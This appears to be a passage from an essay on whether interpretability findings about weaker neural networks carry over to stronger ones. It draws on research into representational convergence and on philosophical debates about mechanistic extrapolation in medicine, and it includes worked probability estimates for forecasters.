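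Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in design, training data and objective. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the representations of models that did badly varied more.

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. The first is the contravariance argument, applied to models that learn many tasks at once. The second is that if there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to reach it. The third is that training favors simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger models. This is a reply to the problem that larger models can also fit the same data in more ways, as in the last column of the table. If they are right, a large network could have ten possible mechanisms but nearly always learn the simplest one.

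They also compared language models with vision models, using pictures and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors matched those of the vision models. But the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means fewer than two shared neighbors if each list contains ten. Random lists from 1,000 pictures would score about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

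Developers' choices may also explain some of the convergence. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that developers often aim for human-like performance and favor designs that suit the available hardware. Models could then become more alike even if other designs would work just as well.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) questions how much these scores show. It points out that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results, and that there is no consensus on what the representations are supposed to converge to. It adds that similarity depends on the data used for the comparison as well as on the models. For example, two vision models might agree closely on photographs of cats and trucks but not on photographs of similar birds.

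A measure based on distances can mislead, because two networks that contain the same information can differ in which photographs are closest. Suppose two networks record the brightness and size of the object in a photograph. Photograph Q differs from P by 1 in brightness, and R differs from P by 1.5 in size. In the first network, the squared distance from P is 1 for Q and 2.25 for R, so Q is closer. If the second network has three copies of the brightness unit, the squared distances are 3 and 2.25, so R is closer.

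Even a perfect score wouldn't show that two networks share a mechanism. For example, the Clock and Pizza networks both place numbers around circles but add them differently. Trott suggests that if Huh and colleagues are right, we might also expect larger and better language models to converge on similar mechanisms. This hypothesis is reasonable but needs evidence about what the models do with their representations.

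### What a proof of convergence assumes

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to formalize the contravariance principle mathematically. They distinguish two kinds of similarity between networks. Under weak alignment, a linear formula converts the activity of a layer in one network into that of a layer in the other. Under strong alignment, individual units match, apart from scale.

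Their first theorem says that for hard enough tasks, weak alignment in two successive layers forces strong alignment in the earlier one. The reason is easiest to see for a common type of unit that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into 0. Its response therefore bends at zero. A linear formula can't remove a bend or move it, so if the two networks still match after these units have acted, their bends must be in the same places. At least this share of the first network's units then has a match:

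m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of them that a network of this design needs to do the task. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 600 of them, at least 60 percent match. Yamins and Nayebi treat m as a measure of how hard the task is.

Under the second theorem, two networks that are weakly aligned in their last layer and have no redundant units are almost always strongly aligned in the earlier layers too. Yamins and Nayebi prove that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible parameters. But training doesn't choose parameters at random, and they acknowledge that it could in principle favor the exceptions, though they see no reason to expect this.

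They also don't know how close real networks are to having no redundant units. They argue that the units added to larger language models seem to do useful work, since the models keep improving as they grow. This argument is plausible but indirect, and they say finding out would take experiments such as removing units or retraining narrower networks.

The second theorem's main limitation for extrapolation is that it requires agreement in the last layer. A weak model and a strong one that often give different answers don't agree there. An approximate version of the theorem tolerates small disagreements, but its guarantee weakens as the disagreement grows. Yamins and Nayebi set aside one group of comparisons partly because many of the networks in it performed poorly, and so were outside the range in which they expect convergence.

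Ann Huang and colleagues experimented on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. On harder tasks, networks with different random starting points became more alike in how their activity changed over time, but less alike in their parameters. So whether harder tasks leave less variety depends on the level of description. After studying one such network, a researcher might reasonably expect another to have a similar pattern of activity, but not similar connections producing it.

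### What a robust agent must know

A different argument starts from what an agent needs to know to cope with change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent which does well under a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

1. The agent's decision doesn't alter the environment. Diagnosing a disease fits this condition, but steering a car doesn't.
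2. The best decision depends on what the environment is like, so the agent can't succeed by always doing the same thing.
3. The agent does nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of interventions on the environment's variables, including random mixtures of interventions. It knows which change has occurred but can't retrain.

Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal relations among all the variables that affect its success, except in some finely tuned environments. The reconstruction is exact if the agent always makes the best decision. If the agent does slightly worse, the reconstruction is approximate and may leave out weak causal relations.

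To see how decisions can reveal this much, suppose an agent has to guess whether a patient is infected and gets a point for being right. The share of patients infected is p. The agent then learns that doctors have cured a randomly chosen share q of all patients, whether or not they were infected. The infected share is now (1 − q)p, so the best guess changes from "infected" to "healthy" when this falls to one half. If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.375, then

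p = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8.

An observer has learned the infection rate without asking for it. Richens and Everitt use the same idea in their proof, where they find the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes. By intervening on other variables too, the observer can work out which variables affect which others.

The example also shows why the theorem constrains what an agent represents more than how it computes. One agent could store the infection rate, 0.8, and calculate the best guess each time, while another could store only the switching point, 0.375. They would make the same decisions, and an observer could derive the infection rate from either. Richens and Everitt say that the agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and both agents fit that description. The proof applies however an agent is built or trained, so we can't use it to determine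 which of these mechanisms the agent has.

Examining a model's internals can reveal more in particular cases. Richens and Everitt cite a study of a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had learned a representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

The third assumption is very demanding, since few real systems do nearly as well as possible after every such change. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes will have learned a less complete causal model. They also expect their result to extend to agents whose decisions alter the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that claims to show this.

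Yamins and Nayebi describe a related result from *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026). If two systems do almost perfectly on the same tasks and neither contains anything unnecessary, each one's internal states can be converted into the other's. But the conversion could be very complicated, and Sutter and colleagues showed that complicated enough conversions can match almost any network to any algorithm.

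These results fit Block's view that different realizers can share features because they face the same constraints. If very robust agents all learn the true causal structure of their environment, a forecaster can best predict what such an agent will know about infections by studying infections, rather than by studying a weaker agent, whose model of them may be incomplete or wrong.

### The same picture from different networks

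*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs match almost perfectly. Each network draws a single picture of a skull by taking the position of each point and returning its color, so the picture shows the network's entire behavior.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures with no fixed goal. They saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the networks behind the chosen pictures. Kumar and colleagues made the second network by giving the same design random parameters and training it in the ordinary way to reproduce the skull.

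Each unit's activity can also be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork, and symmetry appears only in its final layer.

Changing a single parameter in the evolved network can make the skull open its mouth or wink, whereas doing so in the trained network produces meaningless distortions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still disagree under intervention.

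Kumar and colleagues call the disorganized kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea with several disconnected pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect one another. They think large language models may have the same problem. When they asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time.

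The wrong answer in this example suggests, but doesn't show, that GPT-3 had separate mechanisms for adding animals and stationery. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become subtler or disappear in larger models, but argue that the internal disorder could remain. The skull example shows that this is possible, but researchers would have to look inside the larger models to find out whether it happens.

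A defender of contravariance could reply that drawing one picture is an easy task. If the networks also had to draw the skull winking or with its mouth open, a network that treated the two sides as unrelated might learn this less easily. But the comparison shows that the training method can affect a network's internal organization even when the outputs match. This is a problem for forecasters because developers often change their training methods between models.

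### One family of circuits, different members

The Picbreeder comparison involved two very different ways of producing a network. *A Toy Model of Universality* examined networks trained in similar ways, on tasks that generalize adding on a clock. In the main example, a network was given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and had to find the single rearrangement with the same effect as applying one after the other.

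The network solved this by turning each rearrangement into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplying the two matrices and comparing the product with each possible answer. There are several basic ways to write rearrangements as matrices. The simplest uses a single number, +1 for an even rearrangement and −1 for an odd one. Two odd rearrangements in a row make an even one, which matches (−1) × (−1) = +1.

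For five objects there are six useful ways of this kind, each giving a separate circuit, and a network can use any combination of them. One of the six circuits tracks only parity, which can't identify the answer alone because 60 rearrangements are even and 60 are odd. Any combination that includes at least one of the other five circuits can identify it, with or without the parity circuit, so 2 × (2⁵ − 1) = 62 combinations could work.

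The main network used two circuits. It learned the parity circuit by about epoch 250 and the other at around epoch 50,000. Together they accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in its output scores. Networks with other random starting points or settings also used circuits from this family, but they differed in which circuits they used, how many, and the order in which they learned them.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish a strong claim, that networks trained in similar ways learn the same circuits, from a weak one, that they follow the same principles but apply them differently. The results support the weak claim and count against the strong one. Someone who had studied one network could therefore have predicted that another would multiply matrices, but not which matrices it would use.

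### Does convergence make weak models a good guide?

If strong models converge on similar mechanisms, that would justify projecting from one strong model to another, perhaps even between developers. It wouldn't by itself justify projecting from a weak model to a strong one, and the contravariance argument gives a reason to doubt that projection. A weak model fails at some tasks that strong models can do, so strong models can't be relying solely on the weak model's mechanism for those tasks.

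The stronger model may still use the weak model's mechanisms for tasks the weak model can do. But a more general mechanism would pass the same tests, so we can't infer from adding harder tasks which mechanism the stronger model will use for the old tasks.

Huh and colleagues' results fit this worry. If weak models are weak in different ways, a researcher who studies one may learn something peculiar to it. Huh and colleagues also think a model with a million parameters might plausibly use quite different representations to detect a dog than one with a billion. Their explanation of convergence is about what happens as models grow, so it predicts change between small models and large ones.

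Trott found a milder version of this pattern in heads that attend to the preceding token. Across Pythia models of different sizes, the development of these heads was more closely correlated in larger models. Even the smallest models developed such heads, though, so weak models can vary more than strong ones and still share some mechanisms with them.

If more capable models converge on similar mechanisms, the best model to study is usually the most capable one whose internals researchers can inspect. It can already do more of the tasks that the next model will have to do, so fewer of its mechanisms should need replacing. But among the best models that Huh and colleagues compared, the agreement between language and vision models was still rising with ability. Those models hadn't settled on a final representation, so even the strongest might have differed from its successors.

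Researchers who have only a weak model can check whether its mechanism could do the harder task. An attention head that matches exact tokens and copies what came next can't translate a sentence from French, so researchers know before looking inside a model that translates that it must have some other mechanism. If the weak model's mechanism could do the harder task, it remains a candidate, but other mechanisms might do the task equally well.

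## Weighing the two considerations for a more capable system

Even if a weak model's mechanism could do a harder task, a stronger model may not use it. Suppose a forecaster has an account of the weak model's mechanism and a trend in test scores, but the stronger model doesn't exist yet. A simple calculation with invented numbers can illustrate how much weight the forecaster should give the account.

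Let s be the probability that the target uses the mechanism that researchers studied. Let a be the probability that some claim about the target is true if it does use that mechanism, and b the probability that the claim is true if it doesn't. The mechanistic estimate has the same form as the transport formula, with mechanisms in place of groups:

s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose a is 0.95 and b is 0.4. If the forecaster is 90 percent confident that the target uses the mechanism, the estimate is

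0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895.

If s is only 0.3, it is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.565.

Suppose also that extrapolating the trend in test scores gives a probability of 0.7. The mechanistic estimate is higher than that only when s exceeds (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.95 − 0.4), or about 0.55.

A higher estimate can have less evidence behind it. The forecaster may have guessed that s is 0.9, while the 0.7 may come from a trend that correctly predicted the last five models. The higher estimate is also less accurate if the claim turns out to be false.

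### What moves the numbers

The value of s should fall as the capability gap grows, especially if the target can do tasks that the study system can't. It should be higher if the two models have the same architecture and training objective. If the contravariance principle is right, s may also be higher between two strong models than between a weak one and a strong one.

A coarser description of the mechanism fits more models, which raises s, but it can lower a for claims that depend on the details it leaves out.

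Even if the target has exactly the same mechanism, a can be below 1 because something else in the target may counteract that mechanism. Philosophers call this masking. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) gives the example of Anitschkow, who in 1933 had compelling evidence that dietary cholesterol causes atherosclerosis in rabbits and that humans share the mechanism responsible. But rats and some other animals that aren't herbivores didn't show the effect, so they might have had a counteracting mechanism, and humans might have had one too. Similarly, a large language model could have the copying circuit and still copy familiar words after researchers ablate the circuit, because the model can also copy those words by their meaning.

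The value of b depends largely on what training rewards. Copying lowers the training loss, so a model without induction heads will probably learn to copy in some other way. Training gives much less reason to expect a model with a different mechanism to fail on the same unusual inputs.

For induction heads, s also depends on the type of claim. On present evidence, it should be highest for the claim that they exist, lower for claims about how they work, and lowest for claims about their role in few-shot learning.

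### Two claims about a larger model

The first claim is that a larger language model will copy a repeated string of random tokens. Here s is the probability that the model copies with induction heads. The second claim is that ablating the model's induction heads, but not its function-vector heads, will reduce few-shot accuracy much more than ablating random heads. In this case, s is the probability that the model relies on induction heads for few-shot learning.

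| Claim | a | b | Estimate if s = 0.9 | Estimate if s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will copy random tokens | 0.98 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Ablating induction heads will greatly reduce few-shot accuracy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.34 |

For the first claim, a forecaster can be badly wrong about s and still give nearly the same estimate, so studying the circuit adds little to what we can infer from test scores. For the second claim, the same mistake changes the estimate by 0.48. Yin and Steinhardt's results for models with more than a billion parameters suggest a value closer to the last column.

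Changing s changes the estimate by (a − b) times the change in s. Knowing a mechanism therefore matters most for claims that would probably be false without that mechanism, and multiple realizability also weakens these claims the most.

### Which models to count

One objection is that nobody knows which models to count when estimating s, which statisticians call the reference class problem. In Li and colleagues' experiments on shuffled objects, for example, how often networks learned the associative method depended on their design and earlier training. A forecaster predicting whether a new network will use that method would therefore get different estimates depending on which networks they counted, and the new network may not closely resemble any of them.

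Behavioral forecasts have the same problem. For example, a projection of Epoch AI's index depends on whether the forecaster includes data from the years before the index's growth sped up.

A reasonable response is to try several values of s. In the first example, values between 0.6 and 0.9 give estimates between 0.73 and 0.895, all above the behavioral estimate of 0.7. If plausible values run from 0.3 to 0.9, the estimate could be on either side of 0.7, and the forecaster should admit that the mechanism doesn't settle whether to go above or below the behavioral estimate.

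### Mechanisms nobody has thought of

P. Kyle Stanford (2009) raises a harder problem in *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*. He argues that the most significant challenge to scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories are true, is that we can't consider every serious alternative to a hypothesis. Scientists have often accepted the best theory they could think of, only for later scientists to prefer one that nobody had considered.

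*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* puts this objection in terms of probability. The catch-all hypothesis is that all the available theories are false. If there is probably an unconceived alternative at least as plausible as the best theory, the catch-all should be at least about as probable as that theory. The best theory's probability is then at most about one half, even after evidence has eliminated every other known theory. In the first example, setting s = 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.675, just below the behavioral estimate.

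The objection also affects b, because nobody can calculate what an unknown mechanism would do. If b could be anything from 0 to 1, the estimate lies between 0.855 and 0.955 when s is 0.9, but between 0.285 and 0.985 when s is 0.3.

Williamson describes a case in cancer research where other pathways mattered. By 1982 researchers had established that the chemical DEHP causes cancer in animals. In 2000 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) lowered its rating of the danger to humans, because evidence suggested that DEHP caused liver tumors in rats and mice through a mechanism that wasn't relevant to people. By 2011 there was evidence of other pathways, some relevant to people, and IARC raised the rating again. Evidence that humans didn't share the first mechanism had lowered s, but DEHP could still be dangerous to them.

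Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, offers a partial reply to Stanford. Failing to find a rival theory can be good evidence that there isn't one, if researchers would probably have found it. Let r be the probability, before anyone looks, that no rival exists, and f the probability that researchers would have found a rival if there were one. If they find none, the probability that no rival exists becomes

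1 / (1 + (1 − f)(1/r − 1)).

If r is 0.5, a thorough search (f = 0.9) raises the probability to 0.91, while a poor one (f = 0.2) raises it only to 0.56. Dellsén argues that f depends partly on social and historical facts, such as how long scientists have accepted a theory and how their community is organized.

This reply works better for existing models than for future ones. Researchers can test every head in a small model, so they have a fair chance of finding a second copying mechanism. But if a mechanism forms only in more capable models, they can't find it by searching weaker ones. For such a mechanism f is zero, so an unsuccessful search leaves the probability at r.

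Olsson and colleagues allowed for other mechanisms in large models but didn't describe function-vector heads. A forecaster at the time could have reserved some probability for "something else". When researchers later described function-vector heads, the forecaster could have given them part of that probability or assigned new probabilities to everything. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* points out that discovering one overlooked theory doesn't show that there are no more, and may even be a reason to expect others.

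The forecaster also needs to estimate b, and behavioral evidence can help. If similar claims have held in many models that work in different ways, b should be fairly high even if the next model's mechanism is unknown.

### When the evidence overlaps

Behavioral and mechanistic evidence often come from the same models, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will be overconfident. Suppose the forecaster starts with even odds on a claim. Test scores alone would raise its probability to 0.7, and mechanistic evidence alone would raise it to 0.895. If the two were independent, the forecaster could multiply the odds, 2.33 and 8.52, to get about 19.9, a probability of 0.95. But if all the tested models used the mechanism that was studied, both kinds of evidence could mislead in the same way when the next model uses a different mechanism.

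The evidence can still be useful if it isn't fully independent. Wilde and Parkkinen (2019), in *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*, discuss this problem for animal experiments. All animals share ancestors, which is one reason to expect humans to share their mechanisms. But a result found in very different species is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them. By the same reasoning, finding a mechanism in models from several developers should raise s more than finding it in many models from one family.

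### Requiring both kinds of evidence

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed in 2007 that medical researchers normally need to establish two facts to show that one thing causes another. The supposed cause and effect must be correlated even after researchers allow for other possible causes, and some mechanism must account for that correlation. Evidence of a mechanism helps rule out coincidence or a common cause, while a correlation shows that no other mechanism cancels the effect.

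Williamson applies the Russo-Williamson thesis to extrapolation. Researchers first establish the causal claim in the study population. They then establish that the target population has a similar mechanism and that nothing there is likely to cancel its effect. They can then use the study result as evidence of a correlation in the target, where direct evidence is weak or missing.

His main example is IARC's assessment of benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in tobacco smoke and coal tar. IARC didn't have adequate studies of whether the chemical causes cancer in people. But it caused cancer in eight animal species, and researchers had found important steps of the same mechanisms in exposed people. Chimney sweeps and coke-oven workers, for instance, had a product of the chemical bound to their DNA. IARC therefore classified it as carcinogenic to humans. IARC only had to decide whether the chemical could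 cause cancer. Wilde and Parkkinen note that predicting how much it raises the risk would require closer similarity between the mechanisms in animals and humans.

For AI, the thesis suggests using test scores to check that a mechanism has the expected overall effect, and evidence from inside the model to check why the scores rise. But researchers can't do either for a model that doesn't exist yet, whereas IARC could at least study exposed people.

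### Is evidence of mechanisms indispensable?

Critics of the thesis argue that researchers can establish causes without establishing mechanisms. Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, defends their example of smoking. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded that smoking causes lung cancer and suggested restricting it in public places, although researchers hadn't yet established how smoking causes the disease. A defender of the thesis can reply that large studies of smokers had already shown that some mechanism must exist. Wilde doubts that such studies can establish this, because they reveal so little about the mechanism. Donald Gillies proposes a weaker thesis, which requires only that a mechanism be plausible.

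This dispute matters less for a trained network, since some mechanism inside it produces its answers. Extrapolation depends on whether the stronger model's mechanism is similar enough to the one researchers studied.

Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, deny that researchers always need evidence about that either. For example, researchers can compare groups of patients to find out whether people respond differently to the same drug. Knowledge of mechanisms may suggest which groups to compare, but ordinary medical experience may too.

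They add that mechanisms are at least as sensitive to context as correlations. For example, extra exercise makes soldiers on a fixed diet lose weight. In people who choose their own meals, the same exercise burns calories but also increases hunger, so they may eat more and even gain weight.

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss without identifying its circuits, which supports the view that extrapolation doesn't always require evidence of mechanisms. Such evidence is harder to do without when a claim concerns conditions that testers can't reproduce and different mechanisms would lead to different outcomes.

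Pérez-González and Iranzo think evidence of mechanisms is more reliable for blocking an extrapolation than for supporting one. Researchers need only one relevant difference between the two systems to block it, but have to compare nearly all the stages at which the systems might differ to support it. For example, IARC didn't extrapolate from male rats to humans for d-limonene, because the rats' kidney damage depended on a protein that only male rats have.

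In the forecaster's calculation, finding such a difference reduces s to zero and leaves b. It doesn't show that the claim is false, and Pérez-González and Iranzo don't suggest that it does. They argue that other differences in the target are very unlikely to compensate exactly for the one found. Their argument is less convincing for trained networks, because training can push networks with different mechanisms toward the same outputs, as it did with the Clock and Pizza networks. A difference in mechanism is therefore a good reason to doubt a projection about internal steps or unusual failures, but a weaker reason to doubt one about an ability that training rewards.

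### Looking for the mechanism later

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* compares scientists to masons who start a cathedral they won't live to see finished, because evidence that no better theory exists may take generations to arrive. AI forecasters may find out much sooner whether their assumptions were right, because developers may build the stronger model within a few years.

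A forecaster who has named a mechanism can ask researchers to look for it. In the first example, finding it would raise the estimate to 0.95, and establishing that the model uses a different mechanism would lower the estimate to 0.4. Researchers could look for the mechanism before anyone relies on the model, even if they can't reproduce the conditions the claim is about. If they had only a trend in scores, they would have no mechanism to look for, although they could test whether the trend continues.

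An unsuccessful search may not settle the question. Suppose s was 0.9, researchers would find the mechanism 80 percent of the time if the model used it, and they never report one that isn't there. If they don't find it, s falls to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.64,

and the estimate falls to about 0.75. That is still above the behavioral estimate, so researchers would have to search more thoroughly before the forecaster had good reason to abandon the mechanism.

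Researchers can't search for a mechanism nobody has thought of in the same way. But they may be able to tell that the stronger model works differently, because Sun and Toneva's test can indicate that two models have different interpretations without identifying either interpretation.
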